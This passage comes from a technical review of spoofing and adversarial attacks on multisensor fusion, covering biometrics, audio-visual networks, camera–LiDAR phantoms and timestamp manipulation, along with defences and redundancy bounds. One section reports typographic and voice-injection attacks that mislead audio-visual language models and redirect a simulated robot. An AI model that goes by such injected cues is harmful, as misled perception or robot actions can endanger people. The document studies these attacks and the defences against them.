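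The minimum rule accepts someone only if the scores for both traits reach the same threshold, so it is equivalent to AND. AND accepted the fewest impostors in the earlier calculation, but it also rejected 14% of genuine users. To reject only 2% of genuine users, Biggio and colleagues had to set the threshold so low that 3.8% of impostors passed without faking either trait.

The extended likelihood ratio, one of two rules that Rodrigues and colleagues designed to resist forgery, is based on the assumption that a fake scores like the real trait. The actual fakes scored between impostors and genuine users, and the rule accepted more of them than the ordinary likelihood ratio did. The classifier trained on more realistic simulations accepted the fewest fake fingerprints but the most fake faces. These rankings are uncertain because the results varied widely over 25 runs. The sum rule's 23.2%,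 for example, has a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

A system that combines several traits may be harder to fool than one that uses a single trait, even if faking one trait can defeat it. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reports that fused systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single-trait ones under the sum, product and Bayes rules.

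### What training rewards

In learned fusion, no designer chooses how much each channel counts. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss on a set of examples,

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x_1,\dots,x_k),\,y)\big],$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the inputs from $k$ channels and $y$ is the right answer. In honest recordings, a clear accordion sound nearly always comes with an accordion, so a network can reach a low loss by letting the sound settle the question. Hardly any examples combine the sound of one instrument with a picture of another. Training therefore gives the network no reason to limit the influence of the sound. The features inside the network usually have no upper limit either, so an attacker can push them far beyond any value that occurred in training.

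Withstanding a forgery in channel $i$ requires a different quantity to be low:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots,x_k),\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to that channel and $\epsilon$ limits its size. A network can have a very low average loss on unaltered data but a very high loss by this measure.

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, measured the difference for networks that recognise musical instruments or human activities from a video frame and its sound. The attacker knew the whole network but could make only small changes that people would barely notice. The table gives the percentage of clips recognised. The last two columns are for separate, unattacked networks that each use only one input.

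| Task | Both clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Sound-only network | Picture-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 instruments | 88.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 59.6 | 81.7 |
| 27 activities | 72.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 36.0 | 66.1 |

When the attacker altered the sound but left the picture clean, the fused network recognised 6.7% of the instruments, less than the roughly 9% expected from guessing. A network given only the picture recognised 81.7%, so ignoring the sound would have been much better than fusing it. Sound alone was less accurate than the picture alone in both tasks, so the result also shows that a weak cue can override a strong one.

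These figures are for the strongest of three attacks, which refines its changes to the input over many small steps. A one-step attack left the instrument network with 50.0% accuracy when it altered the sound and 25.0% when it altered the picture.

In other tests, the clean channel did help. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on a network that labels sound events in YouTube clips. Attacking the sound lowered the fused network's mean average precision from 0.427 to 0.310. An attack of the same size lowered a sound-only network's score from 0.383 to 0.183, so the clean picture prevented part of the damage. But attacking the picture lowered the fused score to 0.339, below the 0.383 that the sound-only network scored on clean clips.

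The same researchers also tested a network on 34 kinds of activity that make a sound. Attacking the picture reduced its accuracy from 86.5% to 6.6%, while attacking the sound reduced it only to 85.6%. The network evidently resisted forged sound because it relied almost entirely on the picture, which also means that sound can't correct many of its camera errors.

### A theorem about some samples

Li and colleagues also state a theorem that, for at least one sample, a change to one channel alters the fused label despite being no larger than the change needed to fool that channel's own classifier.

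The proof assumes two classes and a fusion rule that adds one score from each channel. A negative total means the first class, which is the right answer, and a positive total means the second. Suppose sound gives $-3$ and the picture, which is already wrong, gives $+1$. The total is $-2$, which is still right. To fool a classifier that uses only the sound, the attacker would have to raise the sound score by 3, from $-3$ to 0. On the way, the score passes through every value in between, including $-0.5$, where the total is $+0.5$. The attacker has then fooled the fused system with a smaller change than the sound-only classifier would have required.

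If the picture score is wrong by a larger margin than the sound score is right, the fused system makes the mistake without any attack. The proof covers both cases, but only for samples on which the channels already disagree, and it does not establish how common such samples are.

The same arithmetic shows how a truthful channel can help. If the picture had given $-1$ instead of $+1$, the total would have been $-4$, and the attacker would have had to raise the sound score by more than 4 to change the label. Under this simple rule, a second channel makes an attack harder on samples that channel classifies correctly and easier on samples it gets wrong. The theorem shows that more channels don't always help, but they may still help most of the time, and experiments are needed to measure how often.

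### Three inputs, one of them altered

Two channels cannot outvote each other, so a fairer test of the voting argument needs at least three. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked one input at a time in three tasks:

- **Kitchen actions.** A network names the action in a video from ordinary frames, a map of the movement between frames, and sound.
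- **Road users.** A network draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a colour image, a LiDAR depth map, and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras.
- **Film reviews.** A network decides from a speaker's video, voice and words whether an opinion is positive or negative.

In the kitchen task, a standard network named 59.0% of the verbs correctly on clean data, but only 0.1% to 0.2% when an attacker altered any one of its three inputs. When Yang and colleagues removed the altered input and trained a network on the other two, it named 50.0% to 55.8% correctly. The attack therefore succeeded even though the two unaltered inputs contained nearly all the necessary information.

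In the road task, average precision for cars was 93.5% on clean data. Attacking the colour image reduced it to 14.3%, attacking the LiDAR map to 1.6%, and attacking the other depth map to 3.6%. With the altered input removed, precision was above 90% in each case. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 79.8% to between 39.5% and 56.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A network that averaged the inputs' separate results did no better: its verb accuracy in the kitchen task fell from 56.8% to 0.4% or less. Yang and colleagues averaged the networks' raw outputs, which have no upper limit, before converting them into probabilities. This amounts to the product rule. An average of three probabilities would have limited a forged input to a third of the result, as calculated earlier. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show that an average of probabilities, or a rule with a cap on each cue, would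 fail in the same way.

The attacker did not need to know how the network fused its inputs. In another test, Yang and colleagues computed each attack against a classifier that used only one input, then gave the altered input to the fused network. Verb accuracy was still at most 1.5%. But the single-input classifier shared its feature extractor with the fused network, so this attacker knew a large part of the system.

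Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder than causing just any error. When the attacker tried to make the standard network name the action from another, randomly chosen clip, the network still named 16% to 19% of the verbs correctly. Spoofing usually requires a particular wrong answer, such as "bird" for a drone, so the near-zero accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well it would work.

The kitchen task comes close to combining appearance, motion and sound, but it identifies actions instead of objects and includes no keypoints. Its three inputs come from only two channels, because the movement map is calculated from the camera's frames. Someone who alters the scene in front of the camera would therefore normally affect both the frames and the map. Yang and colleagues could alter one and leave the other clean because they changed the data digitally. The same applies to the colour image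 and the camera-based depth map in the road task.

### Raising a channel's confidence

Weighting each channel by its confidence does not necessarily limit a forged channel, because a clear forgery can get a high weight too.

Suppose keypoints and motion give "drone" scores of 0.7 and 0.9, each with a confidence of 0.8, and forged sound gives 0.001. The confidence formula by Farhadipour and colleagues weights each score by the square of its confidence. If the sound has a confidence of 0.5, the fused score for "drone" is 0.67. If the forger raises that confidence to 1 and leaves all three scores unchanged, the fused score drops to 0.45 and the system chooses "bird".

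An attacker who knows the whole network does not have to attack the confidence separately. For a fused score $p=\sum_i w_i p_i$ whose weights depend on the inputs, the effect of a small change to the forged input $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = w_j\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The first term is the change in the forged channel's score, and the second is the change in the weights, including those of the unforged channels. A program that follows this gradient exploits whichever change does more damage. Weights that depend on the input therefore give an attacker another way to alter the result, unless they have been trained to resist it.

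The available comparisons fit this argument, but they report only accuracy, so they cannot distinguish the effect of a forged weight from that of a forged score. Tian and Xu added gates to two of their fusion methods and tested them with the one-step attack. The table gives the percentage of instruments recognised.

| Fusion method | Both clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
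| Joining the features | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 |
| Joining, with a gate | 89.4 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
| Adding the features | 88.5 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Adding, with a gate | 89.4 | 33.7 | 44.2 |

The gates slightly raised accuracy on clean data and slightly lowered it under every attack. Most of these differences amount to only one or two of the 104 test videos, so the safest conclusion is that gates trained on clean data gave no protection.

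Gates trained on attacked examples do offer some protection. In the kitchen task, Yang and colleagues trained a gated network this way, and it correctly named 21% to 36% of the verbs under attack, while standard fusion named almost none. That is still well below the 50% or more that a network named once they removed the altered input.

Fingerprint and face systems have long used sample quality in a similar way. But quality describes the sample and not its origin, so a sharp photograph of a face may have higher quality than the real face in poor light. The rules by Rodrigues and colleagues therefore also use a number for the intrinsic security of each trait. If the designer sets this number in advance, a better fake cannot raise it.

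Choosing the number is difficult. Rodrigues and Govindaraju noted in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that such ratings had so far been subjective, such as "low", "medium" or "high". The model by Biggio and colleagues provides a measured alternative, the probability that a fake scores closer to a genuine user than to an impostor ($\alpha$ above 0.5). This probability was 36% for the best group of fake fingerprints, 12% for gelatin ones and 0.3% for the weakest group. For faces, it ranged from 0.01% for the group that included wearable masks to 99% for the best photographs. A trait's security rating therefore depends heavily on which fakes the designer expects, and a new material or technique can make it out of date.

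### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues also built a defence that compares the inputs with one another instead of judging each by its own quality. They kept the feature extractors from a fusion network already trained on clean data and added two components.

The first is an odd-one-out network. It takes the features from all $k$ inputs and returns $k+1$ probabilities: one for each input, that it is the altered one, and one that none has been altered. It can work only because unaltered inputs share information. If the frames show someone chopping and the movement map matches, audio features for running water are inconsistent with both.

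The second component is a set of $k+1$ small fusion networks. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one input, and the last uses them all. If $e_i$ is the result without input $i$, $e_{k+1}$ is the result with every input, and $o_i$ are the odd-one-out probabilities, the fused result is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\,e_i.$$

Suppose the odd-one-out network gives the sound a 90% probability of being altered, the frames 3%, the movement map 2%, and "all clean" 5%. Then 90% of the weight goes to the fusion network that doesn't receive the sound. The other 10% goes to networks that do, so the forged sound still has a small effect on the result.

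During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each input in turn, computing each attack against the complete system, including its defence. The odd-one-out network learned to identify the altered input, while the fusion networks learned to give the right answer despite the attack. The researchers left the feature extractors unchanged, so they retrained only about 3% of the system's parameters in the road task, but about 65% in the kitchen task.

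The table compares the defence with the gated network trained on attacks, and with a network trained without the altered input. It gives verb accuracy for kitchen actions, average precision for cars, and accuracy for reviews, all as percentages.

| Task | Altered input | Gated | Odd-one-out | Input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | None | 60.9 | 61.5 | – |
| | Frames | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
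| | Movement map | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Cars | None | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| | Colour image | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Camera depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | None | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| | Voice | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Words | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The defence recovered most of the performance lost to the attacks. On clean data, its results were about 3 points lower than standard fusion's for cars and about 2 points higher in the other two tasks.

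These results come from tests against an adaptive attacker who knows every parameter of the defence. But the attack computed its changes in ten steps, and a longer search might find more effective ones. The test attacks were also of the same general kind as those used in training. Yang and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

The odd-one-out network was less reliable than the final results suggest. In the kitchen task, it identified the altered input in 73% to 89% of attacks, but it also reported an altered input in 33% of clean cases. That false-alarm rate would be too high for a consistency check, but it does little harm here because the remaining two inputs are usually enough to identify the verb. In the road task, where the inputs overlap more, the network identified the altered input in at least 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged about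 4% of clean cases.

Yang and colleagues also compared the separate networks' final outputs instead of their features. In the kitchen task, this identified the altered input only 41% to 55% of the time. Final outputs leave out context that helps show which input doesn't fit, so a check that compares only labels probably misses some useful evidence.

In the kitchen task, verb accuracy under attack was zero when a random network replaced the trained odd-one-out network, so the defence there clearly depends on finding the altered input. The evidence from the film reviews is less clear, because the random version scored 74.5% when the attacker altered the voice, slightly more than the trained version's 73.2%.

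Tian and Xu tried a different approach with only two inputs. They trained the sound and picture features to be as unlike each other as possible, so that each kind of input would form tight, well-separated groups. They also rebuilt each incoming feature using stored features from clean training videos, which removes some of the attacker's changes. Under the one-step attack, accuracy on instruments rose from 51.9% to 73.1% when the attacker altered the sound, and from 45.2% to 53.9% with an altered picture.

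For comparison, Tian and Xu tested an existing defence called PCL, which scored 81.7% with the sound under attack and 83.7% on clean data. They concluded that the resulting network relied mainly on the picture. It scored only 37.5% when they attacked the picture, and it was less accurate on clean data than the undefended network. They therefore recommend judging a defence by its results on clean data as well as under attacks on each channel.

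### Misleading words in sound and picture

The attacks described so far changed signals in ways computed to confuse a particular network. Systems that understand language are also vulnerable to a simpler forgery, in which a voice or a caption states the wrong answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested this on audio-visual language models, which answer questions about video and its sound. They added a synthetic voice to the soundtrack, text to the picture, or both. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters. In one example, the video shows a cat and the added words call it a horse.

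MMA-Bench, one of their test sets, has 49 possible labels and separate questions about what is visible and what is audible. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the attacker's false class. Without an attack, that percentage was below 0.5% for all four models. In the last two columns, the attacker used different false classes in the voice and the text.

| Model | Question about | Voice only | Text only | Both, same class | Voice's class, when different | Text's class, when different |
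|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Picture | 24.3 | 50.3 | 83.1 | 20.5 | 57.6 |
| | Sound | 34.9 | 46.2 | 83.4 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Picture | 2.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| | Sound | 6.2 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Picture | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| | Sound | 6.7 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Picture | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
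| | Sound | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

With Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model anyone can download, a false voice changed about a quarter of the answers about the picture, even though the picture was untouched. The Gemini models resisted much better, especially on questions about the picture.

Forged voice and text usually misled the models more when they agreed, especially Qwen2.5-Omni. On picture questions, however, adding the forged voice to the forged text did not mislead Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.1 Pro any more than the text alone. Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that conflicting forgeries are weaker. This is true when each false class is counted separately, but the two forgeries did not cancel each other out. On picture questions, Qwen2.5-Omni chose one of the two false classes 78% of the time, almost as often as it chose the single false class when voice and text agreed. On sound questions,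 Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the two false classes in 9.2% of its answers, compared with 5.7% when the forgeries matched.

The Gemini models were far more vulnerable on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that require both sound and picture. The added voice read out one of the wrong options, and the share of answers matching that option rose from 9.5% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 10.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 17.7% to 60.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. With on-screen text alone, the shares were even higher, at 56.7%, 41.0% and 73.2%. The attacker has to know the question and its options in advance, and someone placing a loudspeaker near a surveillance camera usually wouldn't know them.

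The effect depends on the content of the speech. With random noise or unrelated speech, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the false option 16% to 17% of the time, about as often as without an attack. Naming only the option's letter raised this to 23%, reading out the option to 64%, and a persuasive phrase written by another language model to 82%. PandaGPT, an older model, was almost unaffected by the voice. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech, so it is another system that resists a forged channel because it makes little use of that channel.

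Sixteen people also listened for the added voice at different volumes. At the lowest volume, they failed to notice it in 77% of ratings, yet Qwen2.5-Omni chose the false option 21.9% of the time, up from 18.3% without the voice. At the highest volume, everyone noticed the voice, and the model chose the false option 54.7% of the time. Many such systems run with nobody listening, so even the loudest version could go unnoticed.

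In a robot simulation, Qwen2.5-Omni received two camera images and a spoken instruction, and had to select one of ten tasks. It selected the right one in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice in the same recording as the true instruction named a different task, the model selected that task in 50 trials. When the second voice's words also appeared in one of the images, it did so in 140.

Chen and Ghadiyaram tried two defences for Qwen2.5-Omni. Telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in the video lowered the voice attack's success rate on WorldSense from 60.6% to 58.8%. Further training on correctly labelled videos with misleading speech lowered it to 52.0%. The same training on clean videos lowered it to 58.3%, so the misleading examples accounted for about 6 points of the improvement.

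## When several channels are forged together

The odd-one-out network by Yang and colleagues learned to find one altered input among three. If an attacker forges two inputs so that they support the same false identity, the unaltered channel becomes the odd one out, and such a defence may discard it.

An attacker can forge several channels at once by putting one physical object in front of several sensors, or by sending each sensor its own false signal. The attacker can also leave the content of the data accurate but disturb the timing that the system uses to match readings from different sensors.

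### What has to match

Suppose an attacker wants a car with a camera and LiDAR to brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. The false signals to the two sensors may have to show the same kind of object in the same place at the same time, and change over time in the same way.

Matching in class means that the picture looks like a pedestrian to the camera's detector, while the LiDAR points form a cluster of a pedestrian's size and shape. Matching in place means that those points line up with the picture. If a point is $X$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres ahead, it appears at

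$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are distances in pixels from the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. At 30 metres, an aiming error of one degree shifts a signal by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person.

The signals must also arrive close enough in time for the fusion software to pair them. A typical LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves about 1.5 metres during each scan.

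Over the next second, the same car would halve its distance to a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. In a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, the image of a person 1.7 metres tall would grow from 40 to 79 pixels, and the distance to the LiDAR points would have to halve too. A forgery that is perfect in one frame can fail a motion check soon afterwards.

Attackers only have to make the forged channels agree on what the system compares. If it compares labels but not distances, the forged distances can be wrong. Suppressing a real object avoids the need for agreement, because if no sensor reports the object, there is no position or movement to compare. But the attacker then has to remove the evidence from every sensor, which can be harder than adding false evidence.

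### One object for several sensors

When an attacker uses a physical object, the signals automatically match in place, time and development, because every sensor records the same object. Cao, Wang and colleagues used this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), where 3D-printed objects evaded all the camera–LiDAR detectors tested. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first physical attack to fool both sensors at once.

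An attacker trying to fool a camera and LiDAR together has good reason to alter an object's shape, because a dent or bump affects both the LiDAR points and the shading in the image. A sticker changes a surface's colour but hardly changes where laser pulses bounce off it. The two sensors are physically independent, but an altered shape can cause errors in both, as fog can. The attacker still has to find one shape that misleads both the image model and the LiDAR model.

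The attack could fool every detector, though not necessarily at every distance and angle. People can still see the object, so a driver watching the road may avoid it. Comparing camera and LiDAR detections would not help, because neither sensor's detections would include the object.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues extended the approach to radar in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues describes it as the first comprehensive study of attacks that use a single object to fool camera, LiDAR and radar together. Adding a third type of sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that at least one will give a correct reading.

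### False distance for a real car

The frustum attack requires forging only one channel, because it uses an object that the camera already sees. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

A bounding box in a picture gives an object's direction but not its distance. In the formula above, multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged. All the points that would appear inside the box therefore fill a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off. If the box contains a real car, false LiDAR points that an attacker adds anywhere in the frustum line up with that car in the picture. The label "car" is correct for the picture, but the fusion software may attach it to the false points, which are at the wrong distance.

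Li, Zheng and colleagues report that the attack compromised all eight perception algorithms in the study, including LiDAR-only and fusion systems, and that existing defences did not detect it. The attacker did not need to know the algorithms' parameters.

This attack forges only one channel and succeeds because of how the system tests agreement. A stricter test could also compare size. With the same 700-pixel focal length, a car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is 35 pixels tall in the image. An object 15 metres away that filled the same box would be 75 centimetres high, which is too low for a car. The real car's LiDAR points would also remain unless the attacker removed them. A small change in distance would be harder to detect with either test.

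### A phantom from two signals

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes faking an object with two separate signals. An infrared projector produces a false camera detection, and a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The attacker stands near the road, in view of both sensors, and does not know the parameters of the perception models. However, the attacker needs a good estimate of how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, or the two signals will not line up.

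Khan and Hasan pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into KITTI road scenes and added matching clusters of LiDAR points, without building either device. They placed each phantom 20 to 40 metres ahead and counted an attempt as successful if the perception system reported the intended class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

| Phantom | Attempts | Accepted | Success rate | Mean confidence when accepted |
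|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The experiment shows what may happen if both physical forgeries work perfectly, but doesn't measure how often they would work. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that sunlight, sensor noise, the car's movement and imprecise timing could all interfere. The phantoms also came from a library of real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so the success rate partly measures how well the detector recognises ordinary objects.

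The paper also gives no results for false LiDAR points alone or a false picture alone, so it is unclear how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. The system was based on PointPillars, a detector designed for LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan say their version attaches visual features to each point, but if the network made little use of those features, the false points might have been enough on their own.

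The pedestrian phantoms were less convincing than their success rate suggests. Their median confidence was also 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would have rejected about half of the accepted ones, and probably some real pedestrians too.

### A replayed or synthetic person

Phones and computers can record a face and a voice together, so someone impersonating the owner may have to forge both. In *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection*, Mandalapu, Reddy and colleagues (2021) distinguish replaying a recording of the real person from altering or generating a face and voice to resemble that person.

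In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), the same group tested both kinds of attack on recordings of 103 people. For the replays, they played videos on an office monitor and loudspeakers and recorded them with a phone. For the synthetic attacks, they swapped faces with one program, generated voices with another, and submitted the results digitally. The recognition system compared each face and voice with the claimed person's and averaged the two scores. The researchers set the thresholds so that 0.1% of ordinary impostors passed. The table gives the percentage of attacks accepted.

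| Attack | Face only | Voice only | Face and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 96.87 | 25.93 | 28.46 |
| Synthesis | 38.77 | 99.68 | 99.83 |

Synthetic attacks passed the combined system about a thousand times as often as ordinary impostors did. But both rates were close to those for voice alone, so the average score seems to have depended almost entirely on the voice. The ordinary error rates show the same pattern. At the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, the error rate in the quietest session was 0.26% for the face, 5.31% for the voice and 4.99% for the two combined. A likely reason is that the researchers averaged the face and voice scores directly, although they were on different scales.

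The 99.83% is therefore little guide to how well two good, independent checks would resist a coordinated attack. Requiring both checks to accept, at the same thresholds, would have let through at most 25.9% of the replays and 38.8% of the synthetic attacks. By my arithmetic, it would also have rejected few genuine users, at most 6.5% in the replay test compared with 5.3% under averaging.

The two attacks would also fare differently against a synchrony check, because a replay keeps the original timing between lips and voice, while the synthetic faces and voices came from separate programs. The synthetic voices appear to have been close copies of the target's recordings, which may explain why nearly all of them passed. Newer generators would probably produce better faces than the 2021 study used.

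Mandalapu and colleagues also combined a detector for fake faces with one for fake voices. At a setting that missed 5% of replays, the combination wrongly flagged 38.8% of genuine recordings, compared with 1.35% for the face detector alone. Here, too, taking a plain average with the weaker channel reduced accuracy.

### A scene that suits the false label

An attacker can also coordinate several cues within one picture. Some defences check whether an object belongs in its surroundings. A speed limit sign in the middle of a junction, for example, is suspicious. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) does this with auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal examples. These networks rebuild unusual combinations of objects badly, so a large error raises an alarm.

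In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an adaptive attack on this defence. Their program first changes the picture to fool the detector. It then works out which internal description of the scene would pass the auto-encoders' check, and changes the picture again to produce that description while keeping the false label. No pixel changes by more than 10 levels out of 255.

In two examples, the attack added a second false object that would plausibly appear with the first. In one, it made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. In the other, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and detect a person on top of it.

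Yin and colleagues report how many attacks fooled the detector and how many of those passed the check. Multiplying the two gives the percentage of all attempts that did both:

| Images | Goal | Attacker ignores the check | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Relabelling | 19.3 | 80.2 |
| | Suppression | 29.7 | 86.0 |
| | Creation | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| MS COCO | Relabelling | 11.1 | 72.7 |
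| | Suppression | 10.9 | 68.6 |
| | Creation | 15.1 | 57.1 |

The check was already set to flag 10% of genuine pictures, and making it stricter would flag more of them. Keeping the details of the defence secret would not have helped much, because attackers who trained their own copy of the system on different pictures still succeeded in 81% of relabelling attempts on PASCAL VOC.

All these changes were digital and could affect the whole picture. When the attacker could alter only the target object, the success rate fell to 79% for suppression, 59% for relabelling and 33% for creation. Pictures with more objects were also harder to attack, probably because more relationships had to fit the false label. Because the changes were made only to the digital picture, a separate sensor recording the scene would still show a car and a car park.

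### Truthful data from different moments

Fusion software uses timestamps to match camera frames with LiDAR scans. DejaVu, a 2025 attack, makes old data appear current. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues tested it on two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and one tracker. The table gives mean average precision for detecting cars and MOTA, a standard tracking score that falls with missed objects, false objects and confused identities. A perfect score on either measure is 100.

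| Delay | MVXNet | BEVFusion | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Camera, three frames | 84.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 | 80.9 |
| LiDAR, three frames | 1.9 | 30.5 | 81.3 |
| Both, three frames | 1.9 | 9.6 | 81.3 |

A one-frame LiDAR delay reduced MVXNet's score for cars by 88.5%, while delaying the camera made almost no difference. The tracker depended on the camera instead, and a three-frame camera delay reduced its score by 73% and raised the number of times it confused one car with another from 10 to 78.

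MVXNet probably still detected many of the cars, but in the wrong place. If a car's distance changes by 10 metres per second, data a tenth of a second old put it a metre from its true position. For a car 4 metres long, the overlap between the old and new boxes is then 0.6, but tests on KITTI usually require at least 0.7.

BEVFusion's scores are harder to explain because they were almost the same for every delay from one frame to five. Cars move farther in five frames than in one, so longer delays should have lowered the scores more.

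When both sensors had the same delay, the tracker scored almost as well as with no delay. The score apparently does not count the delay itself as an error. A delay of three frames is about 0.3 seconds in these recordings, long enough for a car at 15 metres per second to travel 4.5 metres. The sensors would agree on a scene that had already changed, so a check that only compared them would miss the delay.

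The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network and a good deal of knowledge about that network and the vehicle's sensors. Shahriar and colleagues assume that the attacker gets access by using the diagnostic port, breaking in remotely, or tampering with a component before the car is sold. With that access, the attacker can disturb the clocks, falsify timestamps or impersonate a sensor.

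On a test network of three Raspberry Pi computers, false timestamps made the software pair LiDAR scans with the wrong pictures. In a driving simulator, old LiDAR data made the car fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays could make it less precise.

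Researchers have argued that PercepGuard would not detect replayed scans, because a car in an old recording still moves like a car. They did not test this, but the argument is plausible.

### The cost of keeping signals in agreement

Forging two separate signals is harder than forging one, especially over several frames. Suppose each forged signal succeeds in 95% of frames, and failures are independent across signals and frames. One signal would then succeed in ten consecutive frames about 60% of the time, but both would succeed only about 36% of the time. A tracker that bridges missing frames would make the attack easier, while a check on motion would make it harder.

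Little physical evidence shows how well attackers can do this. Khan, Islam and Hasan, in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few targeted fusion. They also criticise the lack of real-world tests and the short duration of most evaluations. Their review includes a simulation of combined infrared and LiDAR spoofing, but two of its three authors also wrote *Cross-Modal Phantom*, so the simulation does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

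The easiest way to coordinate forged signals is to use a recording or object that already combines them. A recorded video contains a matching face and voice, and replaying it takes only a screen and loudspeakers. A printed object keeps its appearance and shape in the same place for as long as it stands in the road, but it takes more skill to design.

How much harder an extra sensor makes an attack also depends on whether the attacker forges each signal separately or uses a single physical object. If radar were added, an attacker creating a phantom from separate signals would need another device to fool it and would have to keep all three signals aligned. An attacker using a printed object would need to find a shape that also misleads radar, but the object would already be in the radar's view.

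## What guarantees redundancy can give

We can't tell from a measured detection rate whether a better attack would succeed, but a guarantee covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has tried. The simplest guarantees come from redundancy, which means having more channels than the system would need if none were forged. These guarantees depend mainly on how many channels an attacker can forge.

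### How many channels must be honest

Suppose a camera gives the label "bird" and a microphone gives "drone". If channels are always right unless they are spoofed, at least one of the two must be spoofed. The labels do not show which, because a real drone with a forged camera image produces the same pair as a real bird with a drone recording playing nearby. Even better software cannot tell the two cases apart if its inputs are identical in both.

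Radar can break the tie. If it also gives "drone" and the attacker can forge at most one channel, then either the microphone or the radar is honest, so the object is a drone. More generally, suppose an attacker can forge at most $f$ of $n$ channels. At least $n-f$ honest channels then give the true label, while a false label gets at most $f$ votes. The true label is certain to win if

$$n-f > f, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge 2f+1.$$

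A system can detect a forgery if one unforged channel contradicts it, so $f+1$ channels are enough to detect $f$ forged ones. If two channels are forged, the system needs three channels in total to detect the attack and five to identify the object. The four types of sensor common in drone surveillance could therefore outvote one forged channel but not two.

### Lists of possible labels

An honest channel cannot always identify a single class. A microphone may pick up rotor noise that could come from a drone or a helicopter, and if it must report only one, it will sometimes report the wrong one. It can instead report every class that its evidence does not rule out. A label then remains a candidate if it appears on at least $n-f$ of these lists.

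| Channel | Classes not ruled out |
|---|---|
| Microphone (sound) | drone, helicopter |
| Camera (keypoints) | drone |
| Radar (motion), forged | bird |

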